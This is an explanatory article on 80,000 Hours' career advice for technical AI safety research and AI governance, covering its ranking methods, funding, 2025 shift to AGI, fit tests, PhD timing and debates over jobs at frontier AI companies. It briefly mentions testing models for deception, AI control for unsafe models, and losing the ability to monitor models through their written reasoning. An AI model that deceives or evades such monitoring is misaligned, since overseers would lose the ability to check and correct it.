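# 80,000 Hours' career advice on AI safety research and AI governance

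## How 80,000 Hours chooses careers to recommend, and how its AI advice has changed

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. It has studied careers since 2011 and grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for the best ways to help others. It publishes career reviews (guides to particular careers), a podcast and videos. It also advises people individually and helps employers find staff. Since 2025 it has put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

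In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would switch its focus to another problem if it stopped believing that advanced AI was the most pressing one. It still considers itself part of effective altruism but aims to reach a wider audience, broadly English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45.

By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. No other donor had given more than £2 million. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. 80,000 Hours also lists Coefficient Giving as an employer on its job board. The entry, 80,000 Hours' *Coefficient Giving*, has a disclaimer about the funding next to a link to the career review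 of grantmaking.

80,000 Hours was part of the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, until it became independent on 1 April 2025. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been a prominent donor to effective altruism, collapsed in 2022. The chief executive of 80,000 Hours then left to run Effective Ventures in Britain, and the organisation had no permanent head until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. In a review published in September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had grown from about 15 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 to 37 in 2024, while its yearly costs rose from $3.2 million to $10.4 million. By early 2026 it had 50 staff, six of whom worked on the website, according to its *Half-year update*.

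### From problems to career paths

To choose which careers to recommend, 80,000 Hours first ranks the world's problems and asks what shortages hold back progress on each. It then looks for careers that would ease those shortages and that at least 30 people could pursue. Finally, it ranks the careers by impact, assuming a person would be equally good at all of them.

To compare problems, staff consider importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would go) and neglectedness (how few people already work on the problem). Earlier versions of the site attached numbers to these. A reader on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, observed that the old scheme came to adding logarithms with equal weights:

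log(cost-effectiveness) = log(importance) + log(tractability) + log(neglectedness)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the factors, so a vast problem that nobody can affect scores badly. Arden Koehler, the website director, explained in the same discussion that 80,000 Hours had moved away from numerical scores because they weren't driving the staff's views and implied more precision than anyone had. 80,000 Hours still uses the three factors as a way of thinking, and the case for AI in the 2026 strategy follows them fairly closely: the stakes could include human extinction, only a few thousand people work on the problem, and laws and norms can still be influenced.

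How far AI ranks ahead depends partly on longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important moral aims. One reader raised a criticism that the philosopher David Thorstad has also made. If the value of preventing a catastrophe lies in the very long future that follows, somebody also has to keep the risk low for all that time, which is more than one career can do. Koehler agreed that this implies reducing existential risk is probably not of "astronomical" value, and so cannot override every other consideration, but she thought such work could still be very valuable.

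Because 80,000 Hours looks for shortages, its list can change even when its ranking of problems doesn't. When the funding available for its top problems grew, it concluded that people to start projects were scarce, and it added a review on founding organisations. It also excludes some careers because they don't have room for enough people. In a post on promising options outside its priority list, 80,000 Hours said that becoming a public intellectual could clearly do a lot of good, but that it could not recommend the path widely because it had few places, high risks, or both. Koehler's extreme case was the American presidency. Trying for it might be worthwhile for somebody, but a guide to it would take up attention that most readers could better use elsewhere. A career may therefore be missing from the list mainly because it has few openings, even if the work is valuable.

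A general ranking of careers has to hold personal fit equal. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a path compared with others who might take it, and it varies too much between people for a single list to include. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to start from a broad list and then choose by fit. Someone who would be excellent in a lower-ranked path and mediocre in the top one should usually take the lower-ranked path.

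The choice also depends on career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improve a person's later options. An intern in the US Congress may spend much of the day answering phones and never work on AI policy, but still gain contacts and knowledge of the institution that a more relevant-sounding job would not have provided. The benefits of career capital come late, however, so a person who expects AGI within a few years has less time to use it.

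80,000 Hours ranks careers by judgement rather than calculation. Koehler said she started from the previous list, surveyed staff and outside advisers for their own rankings, and combined the answers herself without a vote. She acknowledged that her views would have an "outsized influence". 80,000 Hours had two research staff at the time and did not publish the surveys. Readers asked for a formal method of combining the rankings, and one pointed out that the six advisers named on the website all had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were many more advisers than those six, and that the organisation more often lacked contacts with enough expertise than contacts with the right values.

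80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Research process and principles* that experts tend to overrate their own field, because people who already think a field is important are more likely to enter it. To correct for this, it filters experts' views through its own judgement and consults generalists. But it looks for generalists who share its values, and it often draws on research by Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. It concedes that if its worldview were badly mistaken, it would probably struggle to find out. That seems right, so the rankings are best read as the considered opinion of a like-minded group, with one editor making the final decision.

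### What a career review contains

Each 80,000 Hours career review sets out the case for a path and its drawbacks, the traits that suit a person to it, where to find jobs and how to get started. It also gives a rating and a "review status", which describes how much investigation the rating is based on. *AI safety technical research* rates the career "recommended", meaning that it may be the best way for somebody well suited to it to have a social impact, though the review status is "medium-depth". Three outside researchers, Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton and Rohin Shah, reviewed the text.

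80,000 Hours' reviews from 2026 put the practical limits near the top. *AI policy in the US government*, for example, opens with short lists of pros and cons, followed by "key facts on fit", which include that most federal roles require US citizenship. One of the cons it lists is that the path carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance work.

### The AI guides from 2016 to 2024

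80,000 Hours has ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016 (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). For much of that time, its main concern was that a powerful AI system might pursue goals at odds with human interests, and its career advice developed around that concern. In August 2016 it published an AI safety syllabus, a list of reading and courses for people who wanted to study the subject. In June 2017 it published a guide to working in AI policy and strategy by the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

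The technical advice at first leaned towards academic training. 80,000 Hours published a review of machine learning PhDs, by Richard Batty, in the same month as Brundage's guide. In November 2018 it added a guide by Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, on entering safety work through machine learning engineering. In a podcast episode that month with Olsson and the engineer Daniel Ziegler, 80,000 Hours posed the choice as "PhD or programming?" and presented engineering as a fast way into the field.

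Around the same time, 80,000 Hours gathered its scattered recommendations into five broad categories of career and ten "priority paths". It expected the categories to include at least one good option for almost any graduate, and thought the priority paths could let the right person do an especially large amount of good. It also complained mildly that the public's idea of its advice was out of date.

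In June 2023, 80,000 Hours first published its full-length reviews of technical AI safety research and of AI governance and policy, along with one on whether to work at a frontier AI company, meaning a company that builds the most capable models. At the time, its list of top career paths ranked technical safety research first and governance second, as an old menu from its site still shows.

In late August 2024, the week California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance above AI safety research in its career rankings. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the change. Among the reasons are that governance had many more jobs than before, governments seemed readier to act, and experts had grown keen on "technical AI governance", in which people with technical training work on things like tests for dangerous capabilities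 or rules about computing power. Governance was also the less developed field, and the industry had begun to push back against regulation. Good policy might also help with dangers that technical alignment work doesn't address, such as deliberate misuse or a lasting totalitarian state. And 80,000 Hours argued that even a technical breakthrough would need rules to make sure companies applied it consistently.

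This last argument shows that governance is necessary, but not that one more person adds more there than in technical research. A ranking of the two depends on that difference, and 80,000 Hours gave no estimate of it. Another of its reasons was that many people with strong technical records were already moving into governance. That is some evidence of where informed people saw the better opportunity, though each new arrival also makes the field a little less neglected. 80,000 Hours also said the boundary between the fields was blurry and that technical research would still easily be many people's best option.

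### The 2025 shift to AGI

By then AI had been the top-ranked problem for eight years, but the podcast still covered a variety of subjects and the website's writers still worked on other causes. In spring 2025 the organisation decided to narrow its focus. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* bases the decision on the claims that AGI might plausibly arrive soon, that people could still influence it before laws and norms settled, and that 80,000 Hours could help more of them do so. Existing material on other problems would stay online, but the organisation would mostly stop publishing new articles on them, and staff would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI.

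The new test for any piece of work was "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Work that isn't about AI can count under this test, including biosecurity where AI makes engineered pandemics more likely. 80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might not pay off. It referred people with other priorities to two advice services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

The longest objection came in the comments when 80,000 Hours posted the announcement on the EA Forum. Rocky, a commenter who found the AI work valuable and even exciting, wanted it to have its own name and organisation. Rocky argued that an adviser covering many causes had built up thirteen years of refinement, public trust and search-engine ranking, and that no newer project could replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that the narrower focus could fail by its own standards, because if transformative AI were five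 years away, the world would need its specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecasts. An adviser that didn't expect these specialists to share its view of the future could help them in a way that a service committed to one view could not.

The damage to the wider movement was a serious worry because so many people had joined it through 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for anything else.

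A staff member replied that a separate website remained possible, but that the pressing decision was what to do with the existing staff and site. They said the site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was, so leaving it unchanged would have misrepresented the organisation's views. They accepted that the risks to the movement were real, and that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI. But they said it might also reach new audiences that a broad site never had. Work on nuclear and biological risks would stay in scope where it was relevant to a world with advanced AI, and the general career guide would remain central. Another commenter thought the range of people included had already narrowed years earlier, when the organisation turned towards longtermist causes.

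The reply is persuasive about honesty, because an adviser that believes one problem outweighs the others ought to say so. The reply is less persuasive on the point about replacement, since old articles go out of date and the organisation had said it would not research new ones.

80,000 Hours has since softened its claim about how soon AGI will arrive. The original announcement spoke of AGI by 2030. In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept the strategy. A delay of a few years hardly affects the argument about laws and norms, but it weakens the case for hurrying and leaves more time for the kind of broad research the organisation gave up. The September 2025 review reported more energy among staff and a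 new section of the website on AI, though 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the review's brevity made it more positive. These are signs that the organisation changed direction, but they are little evidence of whether the new strategy is working.

### The 2026 list and its key bottlenecks

80,000 Hours then rewrote much of its careers advice. *All our research* lists about a dozen new or updated career reviews between February and August 2026. The titles of its blog posts suggest that its attention was turning to the most overlooked roles in AI safety (in January 2026) and the field's need for more than engineers (in April).

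By the middle of the year 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* ran to 24 paths, six of which bore the label "Key bottleneck", for the careers that 80,000 Hours thinks most short of suitable people:

- AI safety fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who work on the problem
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations, or helping effective ones to grow
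- technical governance, policy work that needs technical knowledge

Technical safety research, AI security, journalism and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) were on the list without the label. Public thought leadership and research management were also on the list, although 80,000 Hours had once kept close equivalents of both off its priority list.

In 2024 the order of the paths reflected 80,000 Hours' judgement, with governance above technical research. The 2026 list is close to alphabetical within each group, so a path's position means little and readers have to rely mainly on the label. The label indicates something narrower than overall value, because a very important field can still attract plenty of good applicants. Technical research doesn't have the label, but it could still be the best choice for somebody with the right talents. The label on grantmaking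 calls for a little more caution than the others, because the organisation's main funder is itself a grantmaker that hires. This doesn't prove bias, since a large funder is also well placed to know whether grantmakers are scarce.

Several of the 24 entries were placeholders when the list appeared. 80,000 Hours had published the missing reviews by August 2026, covering technical governance, scaling organisations, AI policy in the US government, and policy and strategy research. In November 2026, the site's menu had no bottleneck labels. Under AI-focused careers, it listed governance and policy first and technical safety research second, as in 2024, and fieldbuilding third.

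## The advice on technical AI safety research

Technical AI safety research is the search for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. Some researchers test models for harmful abilities such as deception, and some study why a model does what it does (interpretability). Others work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even when the model is unsafe. 80,000 Hours recommends the career but warns that the jobs are hard to get, that researchers disagree sharply about what works, and that some of the work might increase the danger.

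The review of this path is still largely the text that 80,000 Hours published in 2023, with newer links and podcast episodes. In August 2026 it still included a 2022 estimate that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence range of 76 to 536. Its median salary figure of $222,000 was for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, so it is a poor guide to what safety researchers earn now. Its notes on who was hiring for theoretical work were from 2023. On 25 November 2026, the recent articles on the 80,000 Hours website did not include a rewritten version. The old headcount is the most serious problem, because it supports the claim that the field is "highly neglected". In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours counts a few thousand people working on AI risk as a whole.

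### The kinds of research job

80,000 Hours divides technical AI safety research into empirical and theoretical work. Empirical researchers run experiments on current models, which involves a lot of programming. They might design and run a test of whether a model is safe. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that don't exist yet, and many spend much of their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. They might define a property that a safe system should have, then look for an algorithm that has it or a way to check for it. Plenty of research falls between the two.

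The other division is between research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, and research contributors, who mainly carry out the projects. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than the choice of role.

Empirical contributors have to be very good at programming, and many have the title of software engineer. Empirical leads program less but need a stronger grasp of theory and better research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Both can work at AI companies, universities or some nonprofits, mainly in the Bay Area and London.

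Theoretical work takes less engineering, more maths and a deeper knowledge of AI safety as a field than empirical work. It also has fewer jobs, especially for contributors. The Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had some, but 80,000 Hours thinks most are probably in universities, where PhD students do the work. Anyone who wants to lead theoretical research at a university will almost certainly need a doctorate. Another route is to lead empirical research first and then switch to theory.

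### The tests of fit

To help people guess which of these jobs they could do, 80,000 Hours has collected several rough tests, some of them from employers:

- For research engineers, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours". ML is machine learning.
- For software engineers, a hiring manager at Anthropic would want to interview somebody straight away if, with a few weeks' work, they could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.
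- For theoretical researchers, a decent sign is that they could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had planned their undergraduate years around it. The Alignment Research Center also looked for creativity, such as ideas for solving open problems, and for people who had already designed algorithms, proved theorems or put loose concepts into formal terms. It wanted them to know a wide range of maths and computer science, and to have thought hard about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to aim at what people want. In 2023 it was open to hiring people with no research background.
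- For research leads, the main test is whether they could get a PhD, since the vast majority of leads have one. To enter a top-20 machine learning programme, an applicant would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML.

The Google DeepMind and Anthropic tests predict whether someone would get an interview, not whether they would get a job. They also date from before AI could do much of the task. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, the length of the coding and machine learning tasks that AI can complete now doubles every four months. Somebody who reproduces a paper today can have an AI write much of the code, so finishing is weaker evidence of programming skill than it was in 2023. It may still show whether they can notice that a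 result is wrong. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Zershaaneh Qureshi on its podcast in May 2026 that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever.

The PhD test for theorists has a different weakness, which is that people have to guess how they would have done if their past had been different. They could easily overestimate or underestimate themselves. They would probably learn more by trying an open problem for a few weeks.

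### What to study, and a worked example

80,000 Hours suggests learning to program in Python first, then learning the maths, basic machine learning and AI safety, in that order. The maths is mostly calculus and linear algebra, with some probability. It matters much less than programming and practical machine learning, and the way to learn it is to solve exercises. A common first project in machine learning is to build a small neural network that recognises handwritten characters, which also teaches the software library PyTorch. Some engineering jobs require little knowledge of AI safety, but knowing the basics helps people get hired and judge whether a project is useful.

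After that, the advice depends on the job. For empirical work, 80,000 Hours recommends reproducing published papers and studying an area such as language models or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For theory, it suggests reading about one topic for perhaps 10 to 100 hours, then spending about as long trying to develop new ideas about it. It also warns against spending hundreds of hours on courses before finding out what a particular job requires. The review's reading list is becoming dated, but 80,000 Hours published a separate list of 67 resources for learning technical AI safety in June 2025.

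Suppose Ines, an engineer, has written payment software for six years and has never trained a neural network. She has no publications and hasn't done serious maths since university, so she can't yet do theoretical research or enter a top PhD programme. The tests for empirical contributors look more promising. Anthropic's is the quicker one to try, because it takes weeks, and parts of any large machine learning library are ordinary software. Ines finds a serious bug in the way a library loads data and fixes it in three weeks. She has no reason to wait longer before applying, since 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply for empirical contributor jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning.

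Reproducing a paper would take her far longer. At ten hours a week, 300 hours is 30 weeks, and she would have to learn the basics first. So her next step is to apply for software jobs on safety teams while she studies machine learning in the evenings. If employers tell her she lacks machine learning experience, she could look for a machine learning job outside safety, which 80,000 Hours thinks is the best way for many people to test their fit. Or she could reproduce a paper, once somebody in the field has told her it's a sensible choice.

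### Whether to do a PhD

According to 80,000 Hours, the main benefit of a PhD is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. Leads do this work, so a PhD is practically the default for people who want to become leads. Contributors often do better without a PhD, because they can learn more of what they need in a job as a software or machine learning engineer. They can also become leads later, and at some large companies the boundary between the roles is increasingly blurred.

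A PhD takes four to six years and can be lonely. Much depends on the supervisor, who is hard to assess in advance, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking the supervisor's current and former students frank questions. Applicants without publications may also need a year or two as a research assistant before a good programme will accept them, which brings the whole route to five to eight years.

80,000 Hours nevertheless argued that the decision doesn't depend much on timelines. It thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, but that the gain from choosing a path that suits someone is probably larger than the loss from starting later. It was also very unsure when such AI would arrive, which lowers the expected loss from a delay. It said a PhD isn't purely a delay, because students can do useful research, people in any job spend their first couple of years learning, and students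 can drop out if they learn that time is short.

80,000 Hours has since come to expect AGI sooner, and in October 2026 it put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Assuming no major pause, the article's author very roughly gave 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. The author warned that these figures could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

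Suppose a student starts a five-year PhD in 2027, under two harsh assumptions: the doctoral research is worthless, and nothing the student does after a fast arrival of AGI makes any difference. The PhD then helps only in the other 60% of cases, so to break even it has to make the student 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as effective as going straight to work would. If AGI also comes too early in half of the medium cases, only 45% remain and the figure rises to about 2.2. Counting the five years of work the student gives up would raise it further, while a useful thesis would lower it.

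80,000 Hours thinks the differences in impact between roles are usually very large, so someone who would be an excellent research lead but a mediocre engineer could meet that threshold, while someone nearly as good at engineering as at leading probably couldn't. The review's argument therefore still holds for people with a clear talent for leading research, but in borderline cases timelines can now be the deciding factor. Being able to drop out helps less than it seems to, because a student who leaves in the third year of a fast scenario has little time left to use what they learned.

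Todd later addressed timing more directly in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026. He encouraged people to ask when their own impact would peak, rather than exactly when AGI would arrive. He told Qureshi that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence now. This is a better argument for some PhDs than the one in the review. A 22-year-old who would have little influence for several years anyway gives up less by training than an experienced engineer does, even if they agree about when AGI will come.

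Todd takes short timelines seriously. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he told Qureshi that simply extending the growth in AI revenue for three years seemed to imply something like AGI in three or four years. Most students who started a PhD that autumn would still be working on it at that point.

In the same interview, and in his book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, published that month, Todd was optimistic about how many people could help. Qureshi's summary includes Todd's plan for moving into AI risk work within months, which is to take a short course, choose a type of role, ask people at the organisations how to become a strong candidate, apply widely and make something to show employers. But when Todd said that newcomers could do this in a couple of months, he was talking about operations, communications and policy. For research, 80,000 Hours says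 that exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes moved across in less than a year, and that others may need several years.

### Jobs at frontier AI companies

80,000 Hours thinks the top three companies for learning empirical research are probably Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also building the systems it fears. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), 80,000 Hours' recommendation on such jobs is "it's complicated".

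80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at AI companies because these companies have stronger models, more computing power and more information than outside researchers do. It favours jobs in safety research, some kinds of governance, and security, which includes protecting models from theft. It thinks people can reduce risk in these jobs even if the company as a whole is making things worse. A responsible company might also set an example for others. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the safeguards it would need as its models improved, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year.

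The main argument against working at these companies is that most jobs there speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, leaving less time to prepare. Even safety work can do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance. It advises against jobs in making models more powerful, and also in sales, marketing, fundraising and general operations, unless people trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed.

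80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that taking a harmful job is fine because somebody else would take it anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

One of the 11 experts who contributed to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* defended jobs that advance AI capabilities as training. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the work on capabilities, while the experience could make that person much more useful to safety later. About 300 people then worked in technical safety, so one more would add about 1/300 to that work, a proportional increase 20 times as large. But this favours taking the job only if the person does move to safety, and 80,000 Hours warns that high pay and colleagues' views make it harder to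 leave. It is wary of the argument but doesn't rule it out.

Between 2023 and 2024, 80,000 Hours became more cautious about recommending work at leading AI labs. The original version of *Should you work at a leading AI lab* said that "many" roles had a high potential to reduce risk, and it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage. The update changed "many" to "some" and said that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It also described OpenAI's troubles at length, including the departure of senior safety staff and the exit agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising the company. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that it has an indirect conflict of interest over Anthropic, because Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in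 both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Critics have objected more strongly to the job board, where 80,000 Hours lists vacancies at these companies. Remmelt, a critic on the EA Forum, wrote to the board's staff that OpenAI and Anthropic were driving a race to build more powerful AI, and that the listings did not warn applicants of this. Nine months later, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt reported that the staff had removed one software engineering job and changed little else. The board still listed jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support, and still described its vacancies as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems.

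In July 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called for the removal of all OpenAI jobs. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its team working on controlling superhuman AI, but Raemon said the team had received nowhere near that much before the company disbanded it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need more skill and background knowledge than a job board could select for.

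The head of the job board replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer. He too had lost confidence in OpenAI, and had already cut its listings to security and direct safety jobs. He argued that securing even a reckless company's models would be good work, because they shouldn't leak to competitors. Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would know if a job with "alignment" in its title was really about making better products. The head of the board said he relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be straightforward lies. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year. He also rewrote the warning on the listings.

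His argument about security was sound, because the benefit of that work doesn't depend on the company's good intentions. Raemon had the stronger argument about alignment jobs, because the complaint was precisely that OpenAI hadn't kept its word. Waiting a year for publications is a fair check, but people who take the job in the meantime bear the risk.

By autumn 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was asking people already at AI companies to reconsider their jobs. In an appeal on the 80,000 Hours website, he noted that many technical staff thought companies might be able to hand AI research over to AI as early as 2027, or in 2028 or 2029. He argued that anyone who believed this should make sure their role either delayed the handover or made it less likely to go wrong, and should move if it did neither.

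Wiblin gave eight reasons and accepted that all were debatable. He thought that helping to advance capabilities looked worse than before and that the companies needed less help with purely commercial work. He said that the public could not rely on existing safety tests, and that researchers would probably lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning unless they made a big effort to keep it. He saw new opportunities outside the companies, and a large one in working to slow the pace of development. He also warned that staff were running out of time to organise as a group.

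In November, Wiblin went further and called being "a pain in the ass" to AI companies a legitimate and underrated career. He wanted more employees to object openly, and more investigators, subject experts and campaigners to press the companies from outside. The month before, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on evidence he considered weak or nonexistent. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Either way, they make the 2024 advice that people who join these companies should keep enough savings, and enough friends elsewhere, to be able to leave look more important.

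## The advice on AI governance, policy and supporting roles

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use AI. In 2023 80,000 Hours treated the whole field as one career path, with six kinds of work:

- government work
- research on policy and strategy
- work inside AI companies
- advocacy and lobbying
- auditing companies and evaluating their models
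- international coordination

80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy or auditing at the time. It advised people early in their careers to build career capital and wait for a good opportunity to use it, rather than aim for a particular job.

By the end of 2026, 80,000 Hours had separate reviews of policy research, US government work, technical governance, national security and advocacy. It had made auditing part of technical governance. For jobs inside AI companies, it referred readers to its more cautious review of those employers. The new government review covers only the United States, whereas 80,000 Hours' 2023 advice also discussed Britain, the European Union and international bodies, though more briefly.

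### Policy research

Policy researchers work out which rules would reduce the largest risks, whether those rules could pass, and how a government would enforce them. Some forecast how quickly AI will improve. The main example in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. CSET's researchers started working on AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. When the government needed experts a few years later, CSET's researchers testified to Congress, and its founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president.

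This is good evidence that early research can get attention, but weaker evidence about the typical researcher, because 80,000 Hours picked a think tank that succeeded. Several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may prove useless, a warning it had already passed on to readers in 2023. Research takes a long time to produce results, and even after a policy passes, it is hard to know whether a particular report contributed or whether the policy was good. *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours' guide to where to work, quotes a former think tank executive who thought most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments adopted their policies.

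The most important qualification is previous research experience, which can come from a job, a degree or an independent project. Researchers also have to write clearly for a particular audience and choose important questions in a field where many are still vague. People can test their fit by publishing a few analyses on a blog and asking for comments from those whose judgement they respect. 80,000 Hours suggests stopping after about a month if the comments aren't encouraging and the work isn't progressing. They could still pursue research after that, because many people do better with mentors and colleagues, in a fellowship or a graduate programme.

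### Work in the US government

80,000 Hours expects the US federal government to be the world's most consequential regulator of AI, since it has authority over the leading companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. It also thinks putting a policy into practice is often harder than coming up with one, and gives the opioid epidemic as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. A law on AI could fail in the same way if the danger changes after Congress passes it.

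Congress is the easier place to start. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, many staff jobs require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Starting pay is low, and staff commonly work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours favours the Senate over the House, committees over members' personal offices, and the majority party over the minority. Committee staff are more involved in writing laws, so people often start in the office of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. Nearly all the jobs are partisan, so an election can upset these plans. The midterms of November 2026 were a success for the Democrats, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

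The executive branch can act faster. The White House could respond to an AI crisis within hours, but it has only about 2,000 staff, and few people begin their policy careers there. Federal agencies decide much of what a law means in practice. Political appointees set the agencies' direction, but they almost always need ties to the president's party and leave when the administration changes. Civil servants stay on but usually take a long time to reach senior posts.

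For this reason 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, except for people who already have a lot of relevant career capital from outside government. In 2023 it described starting at a junior level and working up as the standard government track. The newer advice fits its expectation of AGI within the next decade, since someone who spends most of that time working up may gain influence only after the main decisions have been made.

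Think tanks and fellowships are the usual alternatives. A junior job at a think tank provides expertise, publications and contacts in Washington, and some junior researchers follow a senior colleague into a new administration. Fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress offer policy experience, training and mentoring, and can help people avoid the agencies' slow hiring process. Many fellowships require an advanced degree. A master's or law degree also helps with senior government jobs, but 80,000 Hours generally thinks a PhD takes too long to be worthwhile for a policy career.

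The citizenship requirement rules many people out of federal jobs, though permanent residents can take some jobs in Congress, and many think tanks hire foreigners. Donating to one party can effectively close off jobs with the other. Intelligence and defence jobs often require a security clearance, which can take many months to get. Current marijuana use generally disqualifies applicants, even in states where it is legal.

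State government jobs are less competitive, and state governments move faster. They also have few technical experts, so one capable person can make a large difference. California passed a law on frontier AI companies in September 2025, and New York followed in January 2026. The main risk is that Congress could override these laws.

### Technical governance

80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* opens with an example of how policymakers can agree on a goal and still write a rule that fails. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. Another loophole let companies rent restricted chips through the cloud. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close it.

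Writing a better rule required knowing which specifications a manufacturer could change cheaply without making the chip much less useful for AI. The example shows that broad political support can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. It doesn't prove that the government lacked people with this knowledge in 2022, because officials may have known about the weakness and accepted it. Governments also need technical knowledge to decide what a safety test can prove, or how to check a company's claims about its models.

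80,000 Hours says there are far more jobs in technical governance than people qualified to fill them. The entry requirements are lower than for safety research. In Washington, a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning can be enough for someone's knowledge to be highly valued. Most decision makers are generalists, so they need someone to explain technical papers to them. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that being a "bridge" between technical and policy people was among the most useful skills. Employers include think tanks, government agencies and independent auditors such as METR, which tests whether models have dangerous capabilities.

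The drawbacks are lower pay than in industry, less job security and, in some roles, much more writing and talking than building.

Ines, the payments engineer who was applying for jobs on safety teams, might find this an easier way in. She would have to learn how modern AI systems work, but some of her experience is relevant because payment companies check who their customers are, and a rule about renting chips remotely would need similar checks. She could spend a month writing about how to design these checks, then ask policy researchers whether her work is useful. If she isn't a US citizen, she should look at think tanks and auditors before federal agencies.

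### National security and the risk of doing harm

80,000 Hours published its review of national security careers in November 2026. This work is attractive because it offers influence. The National Security Council coordinates policy across agencies and has given AI increasing attention, while the intelligence agencies monitor dangerous uses of AI. People can enter through contractors or government, and a security clearance from one job makes them more competitive for others.

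The main warning about jobs at the Department of Defense is that they could lend legitimacy to dangerous military uses of AI. The guide *The US AI policy landscape* lists the department among the promising places to work, but 80,000 Hours' review of government careers says that it carries significant potential for harm and that 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many jobs there. Both statements can be true, because a powerful department can do great good or great harm, but somebody who read only the guide could miss the warning.

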